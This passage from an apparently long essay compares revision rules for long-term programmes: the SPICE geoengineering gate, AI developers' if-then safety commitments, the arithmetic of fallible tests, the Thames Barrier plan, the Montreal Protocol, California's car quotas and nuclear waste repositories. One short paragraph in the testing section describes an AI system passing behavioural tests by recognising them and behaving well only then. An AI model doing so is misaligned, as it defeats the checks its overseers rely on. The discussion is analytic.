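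The councils asked an independent panel to advise them on whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions. According to a presentation held by the US National Academies, its members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. Disruptor League's *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) lists the five criteria that the project team had to meet:

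1. The team has identified the risks, is managing them, and has shown that they are acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts and arranged to review them.
5. The team has found ways to understand the views of the public and other interested groups.

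An ordinary safety review might have covered only the first two criteria. The other three concern what the technology is for and who has a say in it. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, the article that describes this gate, cites Cooper's work on product development, but the SPICE panel judged a project's wider consequences as well as its prospects.

At the councils' request, Parkhill and Pidgeon ran workshops with members of the public to inform the decision on whether the test should go ahead. The team called off the test in May 2012, before the councils had approved it. The laboratory and computer work continued.

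Accounts of why the trial was cancelled differ. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports a team statement that the main funder had not given the go-ahead at the gate. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* gives two reasons from the project leader, Matthew Watson. First, there was no international agreement on how to govern such research. Second, two people on the project had applied for a patent on a related hose system before the project began, and the rest of the team learned of this only about a year into the work. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012) notes that nobody had suggested any improper conduct. These accounts are compatible, because a project still waiting at a gate is easier to abandon when new problems appear.

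None of the five criteria covers patents or conflicts of interest, so the team could have met all five without anyone discovering the patent application. A panel needs to be free to ask about matters its criteria don't cover, and to delay a decision while it does.

Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen drew other lessons in *Nature*, quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a blog by someone who went through the process. They thought the councils should have had the framework in place before the project was conceived, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. Once a date has been announced, any careful review looks like a delay.

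### If-then commitments

SPICE's gate applied to one planned experiment. AI developers need gates for abilities that may appear unpredictably, sometimes partway through training. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in a 2024 essay for handling this with *if-then commitments*. A developer promises that if a model reaches a certain capability threshold, certain safeguards must be in place. If they are not, the developer delays release, further development or both until they are.

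Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" threshold, where OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

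In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies. It found that nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. These counts include a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

A company can also meet the wording of such a promise without meeting its purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted mainly from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some had weakened their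 commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not easily tell a justified revision from a lapse in standards.

The scoring involves judgment and covers only what companies wrote, so a company that behaves carefully might still score poorly if its policy is vague. But the criteria are not impossibly strict, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

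The hardest part of an if-then commitment to write is the "then". Companies know how to restrict access to a model or guard it against theft. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards against loss of control over an AI system. Some vagueness is unavoidable because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. But when nobody has invented the required safeguard, an if-then commitment becomes a promise to stop for an unknown length of time. A developer unwilling to do that should say so before its model reaches the threshold.

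### The arithmetic of fallible gates

Even a developer that keeps its promises will sometimes approve an unsafe system, because safety tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 AI systems come up for review and 30 of them are safe. A test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so 27 safe systems and 14 unsafe ones pass. About a third of the 41 approved systems are unsafe, even though the test gives the correct result for 83 of the 100 systems reviewed.

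The result depends heavily on how many of the tested systems are safe. If only five in 100 are, a system that passes the same test has a 19% chance of being safe. This matters for frontier AI because, without a dependable alignment technique, developers have little reason to assume that most future systems will be safe.

Repeated tests can make the gate better or worse, depending on the rule for combining the results. An unsafe system has an 80% chance of failing each test. If it takes five independent tests, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all of them, so it gets through 67% of the time if a single pass is enough. In the table, 30% of systems are again safe and the tests are independent.

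| Rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Pass any one of five | over 99.9% | 67% | 39% |
| Pass at least three of five | 99% | 6% | 88% |
| Pass two out of two | 81% | 4% | 90% |
| Pass four out of four | 66% | 0.2% | 99% |

A gate that allows five tries and requires only one pass is almost useless, because passing it raises the estimated chance of safety only from 30% to 39%. If the gate requires three passes from the same five tests, passing it raises the chance from 30% to 88%. The gate's designers therefore need to fix the number of attempts and the passing rule before the first test.

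How strict the rule should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would do 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, a system is worth releasing only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe. Requiring four passes out of four would just meet that threshold, but it would also reject about a third of safe systems.

Reviewers also need to see every result. The odds that a system is safe start at 3 to 7. Each pass multiplies them by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and each failure divides them by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If an unchanged system fails once and then passes, its chance of being safe is 19%, lower than the 30% before testing. If it fails four times and then passes, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. A reviewer who sees only the final pass would estimate 66% in either case.

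A retest makes more sense after a repair, but its value depends on what the developers repaired. Of the 59 systems that fail the first test, three are safe and 56 are unsafe. If the developers really fix half of the unsafe systems, 31 are now safe and 28 unsafe, and a system that passes a second test has an 83% chance of being safe.

If the developers merely train the unsafe systems to do better on the test, so that 60% of them pass, a system that passes has only a 7% chance of being safe. The two repairs can produce equally good test scores. Reviewers should therefore ask what the developer changed and why that should remove the fault, and then use a test the developer has not seen.

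The figures for repeated tests hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, passing both leaves the chance that the system is safe at 66%, rather than raising it to 90%. If the second test catches half of the unsafe systems that passed the first, the chance is 78%. An AI system that recognises safety tests and behaves well during them could pass any number of behavioural tests, because they would all share the same flaw. A monitor that reads the system's internal activity might catch it, particularly if a separate team built the monitor and the developer had not trained the system to pass it.

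## Who may revise the roadmap, when and by what rule?

A gate can reveal faults in the plan as well as in the work, such as an impossible date, a goal that is too weak or an unnecessary next stage. Somebody then has to change the roadmap, but the people who know the work best often gain most from an easier target.

### Seven steps at a decision point

The National Research Council breaks a decision point into seven steps. In the earlier example of water in a tunnel that should be dry, the repository's operator would:

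1. gather and evaluate what it has learned so far, such as how fast the water enters and how quickly canisters corrode in it;
2. develop options for the next stage, including a return to an earlier one;
3. update the safety assessment in the light of those options;
4. publish the findings;
5. discuss them with residents, local governments and other interested parties;
6. decide what to do next;
7. publish the decision and the reasons for it.

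The order matters because publication comes before the decision. Residents can challenge the corrosion data while the challenge might still change the outcome.

The options listed in the second step always include going back, partly because a repository's faults develop slowly, and evidence against an early choice may arrive only after engineers have based several later choices on it. Another reason is probably social, since nobody then has to accuse colleagues of a mistake to have the option considered. Managers who reject it have to explain why, because the committee wanted them to judge going back as rigorously as going forward.

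The National Research Council committee leaves the decision to the implementer, the organisation that builds and runs the repository, though it accepts that some countries may assign responsibility differently. As a counterweight, it suggests two advisory groups independent of the national government. One consists of technical experts appointed by a body with no direct connection to the programme. The other represents interested parties such as local governments, universities and labour organisations, which choose its members.

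Neither group can overrule the implementer. The committee also did not specify what evidence should send a programme back, so an operator could complete all seven steps and decide to continue every time.

### Calendars and triggers

A programme can hold these reviews on fixed dates, when a revision trigger occurs, or both.

Reviews on fixed dates are hard to skip unnoticed, and a general review can pick up problems nobody expected. But fixed dates can delay the response to a surprise. If reviews happen every ten years and a surprise is equally likely at any time, the next review will be five years away on average.

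A trigger can start a review at once, but only if someone has chosen the right thing to measure. It must also leave enough time to respond. If a sea wall takes 30 years to replace and the sea rises by 5 mm a year, builders must start when the old wall has 15 cm of spare height left. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, they must start at 30 cm, and a trigger set at 15 cm would leave them only half the time they need.

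Using both rules covers the main weakness of each, because scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody is measuring and triggers allow a revision when a change can't wait for the next review. The combination requires extra monitoring and causes occasional false alarms.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood planners have worked out the combined approach in detail. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) merges two earlier planning methods. Planners first set a minimum standard, such as a flood-safety norm, and list the actions that might meet it. They then use models to estimate each action's tipping point, when it would stop meeting the standard. The date of the tipping point, which the researchers call a "sell-by date", depends on how the future turns out. A rough range, such as 40 to 60 years from now, is enough.

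The planners then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each line is an action, the terminus is its tipping point, and the stations show where planners can switch to another action. In the researchers' example, current policy fails after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, but B would last only about five years. C would last the century in all but one scenario. If C is cheap and planners can afford to switch later, it may still be the best place to start.

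Finally, planners choose what to monitor and which values will trigger a response. The response may leave the basic plan unchanged, correct it or take advantage of an opportunity. If assumptions critical to the plan have clearly failed, planners reassess the whole plan.

London's flood plan is an early example of this approach. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, first published it with its partners in 2012. London depends partly on the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that closes against exceptionally high tides. As the sea rises, the gates have to close more often, which leaves less time to maintain them. The agency therefore limited closures to an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open for more tides.

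Environment Agency staff check indicators of change every five years and update the whole Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures and the condition of the walls. Under its unusual rule for revisions, the heights that the defences must reach stay fixed and only the dates move, so nobody can meet a deadline by building a lower wall.

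The first full update appeared in April 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the main changes, and the table adds the later deadlines from the current plan.

| Task | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
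| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rates in the original plan. But the agency had switched to the highest of the new national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and to a higher estimate of ordinary spring tides. The earlier date upstream therefore reflects a more cautious policy as well as better science. The agency brought forward the barrier decision to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction.

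The review also reopened the choice of how to upgrade or replace the barrier. The original plan favoured two options, but a new economic study found that the alternatives had become much closer in value. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to land for all of them. It is looking for sites in two areas totalling 11 square kilometres, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

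Using an average for the closure limit has already prevented a false alarm. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, which would have triggered a limit of 50 closures in any single year. But by 2020 it had closed more than ten times in only two other years, and the agency had found no statistically significant increase.

In August 2026, the Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates are closing more often than the agency anticipated, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take 30 years to build, which would require a decision by 2030 to have it ready by 2060, or by 2020 to have it ready by 2050. The planned decision date of 2040 would be too late in either case.

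The agency says it is assessing its options, which it had already promised to review by 2030. But on a ten-year cycle the next full update would come in about 2033, and if the officials are right, the agency can't wait that long.

The Thames plan is good evidence that a public body can keep revising a plan in the open for more than a decade. It isn't evidence that London is safer than it would have been under an ordinary plan, because there is no comparison case. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and tested their method only on an imagined plan for the Rhine delta. The Thames planners also know how to build walls and barriers and are unsure mainly of when they will need them, whereas a programme with a missing technique may have no later action to put on its roadmap.

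### The Montreal Protocol

Regulators have sometimes set a schedule before anyone had the technique to meet it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and to clean electronics. Several of these uses had no substitute on the market yet. HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, was still years from large-scale production.

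The negotiators started with a modest target, a freeze followed by a 50% cut, and included in the treaty a procedure for changing it. Member countries had to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

Countries can then "adjust" the timetable for any chemical that the treaty already covers. They must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

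Members used the faster procedure in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much CFC consumption each timetable allowed in developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level.

| Year | Set in 1987 | Set in 1990 | Set in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Between 1994 and 1999, the original timetable would have let a developed country consume a total of 4.35 times its 1986 amount. The 1990 timetable cut this to 2.25 times, and the 1992 timetable cut it to 0.5 times, apart from exemptions.

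Both the science and the technology had changed. By 1988 researchers had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. In 1989 the technology panel reported that industry could phase out almost all CFC use by 2000. Many of the panel's experts worked for companies that used CFCs, so they knew which replacements worked in practice. They also had interests to protect, but a company that had already abandoned CFCs had little reason to hide that it had done so.

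Some of the best solutions required no substitute chemical. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. The treaty could accommodate these discoveries because it limited CFCs without prescribing a replacement.

For the remaining gaps, members agreed in 1992 on rules for "essential uses". A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible and acceptable alternative exists. Existing or recycled stocks must also be insufficient. A government nominates each use and states how much it needs, the technology panel reviews the request, and the members decide. Asthma inhalers were the main case, because manufacturers had to reformulate their medicines and test them on patients. Exemptions for inhalers continued into the 2010s, long after the general ban.

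The treaty had some advantages that other programmes lack. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the same companies could profit by selling substitutes. Engineers could tell quickly whether a new refrigerant cooled a refrigerator, but they were slower to deal with side effects. HFCs, used as substitutes, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members had to amend the treaty to cut them too.

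### California's zero-emission cars

California tried a similar approach with cars and retreated repeatedly. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required the seven largest carmakers in its market to make cars with no exhaust emissions 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January, but nobody was mass-producing a battery that could give ordinary drivers enough range at a reasonable price. The board planned to review progress every two years.

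In 1995 the board asked a panel of independent battery experts whether carmakers could meet the first deadline. The panel concluded that advanced batteries would not be commercially available in 1998, and that 2000 or 2001 was the earliest likely date even if development went well. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put some demonstration cars with advanced batteries on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars in other states.

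The board kept revising the rule after that:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | It cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept 10% for 2003. |
| 1998 | It let carmakers meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean petrol cars. |
| 2001 | It let large carmakers meet all but two of the ten points with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. |
| 2003 | After a federal judge had blocked the rule, it delayed the start to 2005 and let carmakers build a small number of fuel-cell cars instead. |
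| 2008 | It cut the number of fuel-cell cars due in 2012–14 from 25,000 to 7,500, with plug-in hybrids to make up the difference. |
| 2012 | It set new quotas, which it expected to raise zero-emission and plug-in cars to about 15% of sales by 2025. |
| 2022 | It required 35% for 2026 models, 68% for 2030 and 100% for 2035. |

By 2024 these cars made up about a quarter of new sales in California, well above the 2012 forecast. The state had roughly reached its original goal for 2003, about two decades late. The lithium-ion batteries that made this possible had been developed largely for cameras, laptops and phones, outside the industry the board was trying to push.

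California needs federal permission to set its own emission standards for cars, and without it the state cannot enforce the current schedule of quotas for 2026–2035. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that revoked the permission for the 2022 rule, which set those quotas. California and other states sued to restore the permission.

Carmakers in the 1990s expected to lose money on electric cars, so they had more to gain from a weaker rule than from a better battery. The board also relied on the industry for much of its evidence about what was possible. CFC producers, by contrast, had a product to sell if the ban went ahead. A schedule seems more likely to force an invention when somebody can profit from supplying it, though two cases can't establish that.

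### Four tests for slippage

These cases suggest four ways to distinguish a justified revision from slippage:

1. *The decider names the new evidence.* "Batteries will not be ready before 2000, according to this panel" passes. "The timetable needs more flexibility" does not.
2. *The old goal stays on record.* Readers should be able to see the old and new versions together. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a log of changes to its safety policy.
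3. *The decider is independent of the implementer.* The people who have to do the work should give evidence but should not rule on their own request for more time.
4. *Loosening is harder than tightening.* A weaker goal should need stronger evidence, a larger majority or a time limit.

The third test matters because an implementer's request for more time may not be evidence that the date is impossible. Suppose the date is impossible in 40% of programmes, but the implementer always asks for a delay. A decider who receives such a request should still put the chance that the date is impossible at 40%. Now suppose an independent panel calls the date impossible in 80% of the programmes where it is and in 20% of those where it isn't. If the panel calls the date impossible, the chance that it is rises to 73% (0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12)).

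| Test | Thames plan, 2023 | Montreal Protocol, 1990 and 1992 | California, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence named | Yes, new sea-level projections and tide estimates | Yes, ozone measurements and panel reports | Yes, the battery panel's report |
| Old goal on record | Mostly. The agency lists the main old dates beside the new ones. | Yes, in the treaty texts | Yes, and the goal for 2003 stayed in force |
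| Independent decider | Partly. The agency revises its own plan, with outside advice. | Yes, governments decide for the chemical industry | Formally yes, but the board negotiated a deal with the carmakers |
| Loosening harder than tightening | Only for the heights of the defences | Largely, because exemptions need separate approval | No, the board could do either by an ordinary vote |

Some of these marks are generous. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), anyone who wants the full 2012 plan must request it by email. The advisory group for the ten-year review included two of the agency's own directors, along with members from the Port of London Authority and the Climate Change Committee, a public advisory body.

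California's 1996 decision does fairly well, since it rested on evidence from outside experts and the board kept the 10% goal. But the rule was so easy to loosen that the carmakers had reason to ask again, and by 2003 the board had dropped that goal too. Each retreat had some justification at the time. But the industry could expect a weaker rule whenever it was not ready, which is clear only from the whole series, so reviewers should examine earlier revisions along with the latest one.

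The fourth test can go too far. If a goal turns out to be impossible or harmful and nobody can change it, people may ignore it or scrap the whole programme. The Montreal exemptions are a good compromise because they relaxed the ban for particular uses and amounts while everyone else still had to comply. EU lawmakers instead moved deadlines in parts of the AI Act for a whole class of companies, which gives relief to those that were ready as well as those that were not.

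### Promised reviews often fail to happen

All of this assumes that somebody holds the review. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys American environmental, health and safety regulation for examples of planned adaptation, in which regulators commit in advance both to gathering new knowledge and to revising their rules. The idea has since attracted wide interest. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a two-day conference it organised in 2016, with sessions on natural hazards, autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

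The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists, but practice has been much weaker than the rule. The agency set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, under a court deadline that followed a lawsuit. The revision cut the limit by 90%.

Conservation and fisheries have the longest experience with adaptive management, which treats each policy as an experiment and adjusts it according to the results. The National Research Council cites Kai Lee's finding that the approach had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. Lee also thought it should begin only after the opposing sides had agreed on which questions to answer, but people had not used it that way.

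In 2007 the fisheries scientist Carl Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never ran the planned experiments, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in the scientific literature, but only 61 claimed to describe it in use. Those 61 covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support the claim.

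Some managers may have learned and adapted without publishing anything, so these counts probably understate what happened. Walters also drew on cases he had been involved in. But the two studies used different methods, and both found that people plan far more learning than they carry out.

The Thames plan has done better. The agency published monitoring reviews in 2016, 2021 and 2026, though the full update promised for 2022 came a few months late. Unlike a typical conservation project, the plan has a permanent staff and protects property worth hundreds of billions of pounds.

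Programmes with less at stake can discourage missed reviews by choosing carefully what happens if nobody acts. The American lead standard did not change for 30 years because the old limit remained in force until the agency replaced it. By contrast, a CFC exemption covered a stated amount for a stated period, so a government that wanted more had to return with new evidence.

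## What does nuclear waste disposal show?

Nuclear waste disposal is the closest long-running comparison for a programme that starts without its key technique. When governments first set dates for burying spent reactor fuel, nobody had done it. Engineers spent decades developing a method while much of the public distrusted the technology and the organisations behind it. The National Research Council pointed out that even with more research, nobody can demonstrate that a repository will stay safe for tens of thousands of years, so its builders have to rely on models.

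The table compares four national programmes with the clean-up of Hanford, a former American plutonium factory that has had legally binding milestones since 1989.

| Programme | First date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Start burying fuel in about 2020 | The operator has a licence but has not started. |
| Sweden | Start burying fuel in about 2020 | Construction is under way, and the operator expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s. |
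| Canada | Start burying fuel after roughly 60 years of preparation, in the 2060s | The operator chose a site in 2024 and hopes to open in the early 2040s. |
| United States | Start accepting fuel by January 1998 | The government has no repository under development and no date for one. |
| Hanford | Start turning tank waste into glass in December 1999 | The plant began in October 2025, with the less radioactive part of the waste. |

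### Finland

In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for nuclear waste disposal that ran almost 40 years ahead. *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023), an industry brochure from Finnish Energy, calls the plan for finding a site a roadmap. The nuclear companies had to choose and study a site by the end of 2000 "so that the repository can be built if required", as quoted in Palonen's *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (2016). PNNL, a US government laboratory, gives the planned dates as 2010 for starting construction and 2020 for accepting waste. *Selecting the Site*, from Posiva, the company the Finnish nuclear operators later set up to bury their fuel, gives 2022 as the planned start of disposal.

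The words "if required" were there because the government would have preferred to send the waste abroad. One company was already returning its fuel to the Soviet Union, and burial in Finland was the backup. In 1994 parliament banned the export of nuclear waste, so burial in Finland became the only plan. By then the other company had been looking for a site for 11 years.

The search began with the whole country and narrowed to four candidate sites. Posiva's safety assessment found all four suitable but could not objectively rank them by long-term safety. The company chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, where people already lived beside nuclear reactors and where most of the fuel was. Eurajoki could veto the site. Posiva agreed to lease a manor house there and pay for a new centre for elderly residents, and in January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour. The government approved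 the site on 21 December 2000, ten days before its deadline, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

This approval only allowed Posiva to study the site in detail and build research tunnels, according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000). Posiva still needed a construction licence and then an operating licence, and it had no right to compensation if the government refused the construction licence. The approval would expire if Posiva did not apply for that licence within 15 years. According to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Posiva had to confirm its surface measurements at the depth where the waste would go. From 2004 it therefore dug Onkalo, a set of research tunnels designed to become part of the repository.

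Posiva's next gate was the construction licence. It submitted a preliminary application in 2009, three years before the real one, so that the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, could point out missing data early. The government granted the licence in November 2015, about five years after the date in the 1983 plan.

The last gate took longer than scheduled. Posiva applied in December 2021 for a licence starting in March 2024. The ministry asked STUK for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended that deadline three times. In *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent fuel can begin when it is known to be safe"), STUK attributed the delays partly to changes Posiva made during the review. The company had replaced one of the clays meant to slow the escape of radioactive material, so it had to show how the new clay would affect safety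 over tens of thousands of years.

STUK gave a favourable opinion in August 2026 and proposed bringing forward the next periodic safety assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository on 22 October, as Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced. But World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) notes that Posiva can't start operating until STUK has inspected the facility, and that it has not given a start date. Posiva must submit an updated safety case within ten years.

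Under its 37-year plan, Finland chose a site on schedule but will miss the opening date by at least six years. That is an impressive record for a first attempt. The gates also seem to have been real checks, since STUK held up a prestigious national project for more than two and a half years until it had the evidence it wanted. However, most of the public debate took place after the nuclear companies had settled on deep burial, and few independent experts in Finland were in a position to challenge them. Some did object, including the geologist Matti Saarnisto, who said that forecasts of the site's safety after the next ice age were speculation.

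### Sweden

Finland borrowed its method from Sweden. A 1977 Swedish law barred the owners of new reactors from loading fuel until they had shown how to dispose of the waste safely. In 1983 the owners published the current version of their method, which is to seal the spent fuel in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them about 500 metres down in hard rock. They expected to begin burying it in about 2020.

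Since the 1980s the law has also required the owners to submit a research programme every three years, which their joint waste company, SKB, writes. The nuclear regulator reviews it and collects comments from universities, municipalities and environmental groups. A separate council of scientists gives the government its own assessment. The government then decides whether the programme is good enough and can attach conditions to the next one.

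The 1992 programme changed the plan considerably. Test drilling in the 1980s had provoked protests, so SKB began to look for municipalities that were willing to be studied. It also proposed to bury only 5–10% of the fuel at first, starting in about 2008, and to evaluate the results before either continuing or bringing the canisters back up. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further studies in local referendums, and SKB left both. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, next to an existing nuclear power station, over another volunteer. It applied for a licence in 2011, about three years after it had hoped to start burying fuel.

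The hardest technical dispute was about the copper. According to standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with oxygen-free water, and the groundwater deep in the rock should contain almost no oxygen. But in 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported evidence that copper corrodes even in such water. He and his colleagues published further experiments starting in 2007. SKB and Posiva cited a repeat experiment that found no corrosion, and the two sides disagreed about whether the test conditions were right.

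In January 2018 the regulator advised the government to approve the repository, but on the same day the Land and Environment Court, which was reviewing the application under environmental law, said the government should approve it only if SKB produced more evidence about the canister. The court listed five ways in which the copper might fail, including the one Hultquist had reported. SKB submitted more analysis in 2019, and the regulator still thought the design acceptable. The local council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

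SKB received its environmental permit in October 2024 and began work at Forsmark in January 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *Betriebsgenehmigung für unterirdisches Endlager für Atommüll* (2026) lists Sweden among the countries now building a repository. The regulator still has to approve updated safety reports before SKB starts trial operation and again before routine operation.

The court's objection delayed the decision by up to four years and did not settle the chemical question, but it made SKB answer its critics in public. Finland uses the same type of canister, yet the Finnish press paid little attention to the dispute, and the government granted a construction licence before the Swedish court had ruled. Finland may therefore have kept closer to its schedule partly because its debate was less demanding. If the critics are right about the copper, Sweden's slower process will look better than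 Finland's.

### Canada

In 1998 a federal panel found that Canada's first plan, deep burial, was probably safe as a concept but lacked broad public support. A 2002 law therefore required the nuclear companies to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which had three years to compare burial with long-term storage.

The NWMO recommended *adaptive phased management*, which the government accepted in 2007. The plan still ends in a deep repository, but it leaves many of the steps towards it undecided. It allowed about 30 years to find and license a site and another 30 to test the technology there, with the option of moving fuel to a shallow underground store in the meantime. The fuel would stay retrievable for a long time afterwards. The NWMO publishes a rolling five-year plan and must report to the government in more detail every third year.

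The search for a site started in 2010, and 22 communities asked to be considered. The NWMO promised not to build where people were unwilling. By 2020 it had reduced the list to two areas in Ontario, and it planned to choose between them in 2023. In November 2024, about a year late, it selected a site near the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, after both voted to continue. It now hopes to open the repository in the early 2040s, about 20 years earlier than the original outline allowed.

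Of the four national programmes, Canada's is closest to adaptive staging, but it has not yet faced the kind of review that delayed Sweden and Finland. The NWMO still needs federal approval and licences to build, and its date in the 2040s is only a forecast.

### The United States

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the US Congress committed the Department of Energy to a deadline before anyone had chosen a disposal site. The department was to begin taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998, in return for a fee on nuclear electricity. It would study several sites for a first repository and then look for a second in another part of the country, so that no single region bore the whole burden.

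By 1986 the department had three candidates for the first repository: Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a salt formation in Texas, and Hanford in Washington State. Studying all three was expensive, and all three states objected. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain and abandoned the search for a second repository site. The expected opening date moved to 2003, then 2010, then 2017. When the department recommended Yucca Mountain in 2002, Nevada vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto.

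The department applied for a construction licence in 2008, ten years after it was due to start accepting waste. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, calling Yucca Mountain unworkable but not claiming it was unsafe, and Congress stopped funding the project. A court later ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to continue its review with its remaining money, and the commission's staff finished their safety report in 2015. They found that the design met the technical requirements but the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights.

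The power companies had paid their fees but still had the fuel, so they sued. By 2024 the government had paid them more than $10 billion in damages, and the bill grows every year. More than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain at reactor sites around the country.

The American plan was hard to change. Revising it required a new law from Congress, and after 1987 the programme had no alternative site. The promise to the power companies also remained in force even when there was no longer a way to keep it.

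### Hanford

Hanford produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and for much of the American arsenal during the Cold War. It left 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. In May 1989 the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which set dated, enforceable milestones for cleaning up the site in about 30 years.

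The most important technique is *vitrification*, in which a plant mixes waste with glass-forming materials, melts the mixture and pours it into steel containers. Vitrification already existed in 1989, but nobody had used it on waste like Hanford's. AZoM's *PNNL Scientists Play a Pivotal Role in Advancing Modern Vitrification Technology* explains that each tank held a chemically different mixture, which affects the glass recipe. Designing and testing a recipe can take months or years, but Hanford's plant needed a way to do it in minutes.

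The three parties have approved hundreds of changes to the agreement since 1989, most of them small. The main dates for vitrification moved as follows:

| Set in | Less radioactive waste | Highly radioactive waste |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Turn it into a kind of cement instead | December 1999 |
| 1994 | 2005 | 2009 |
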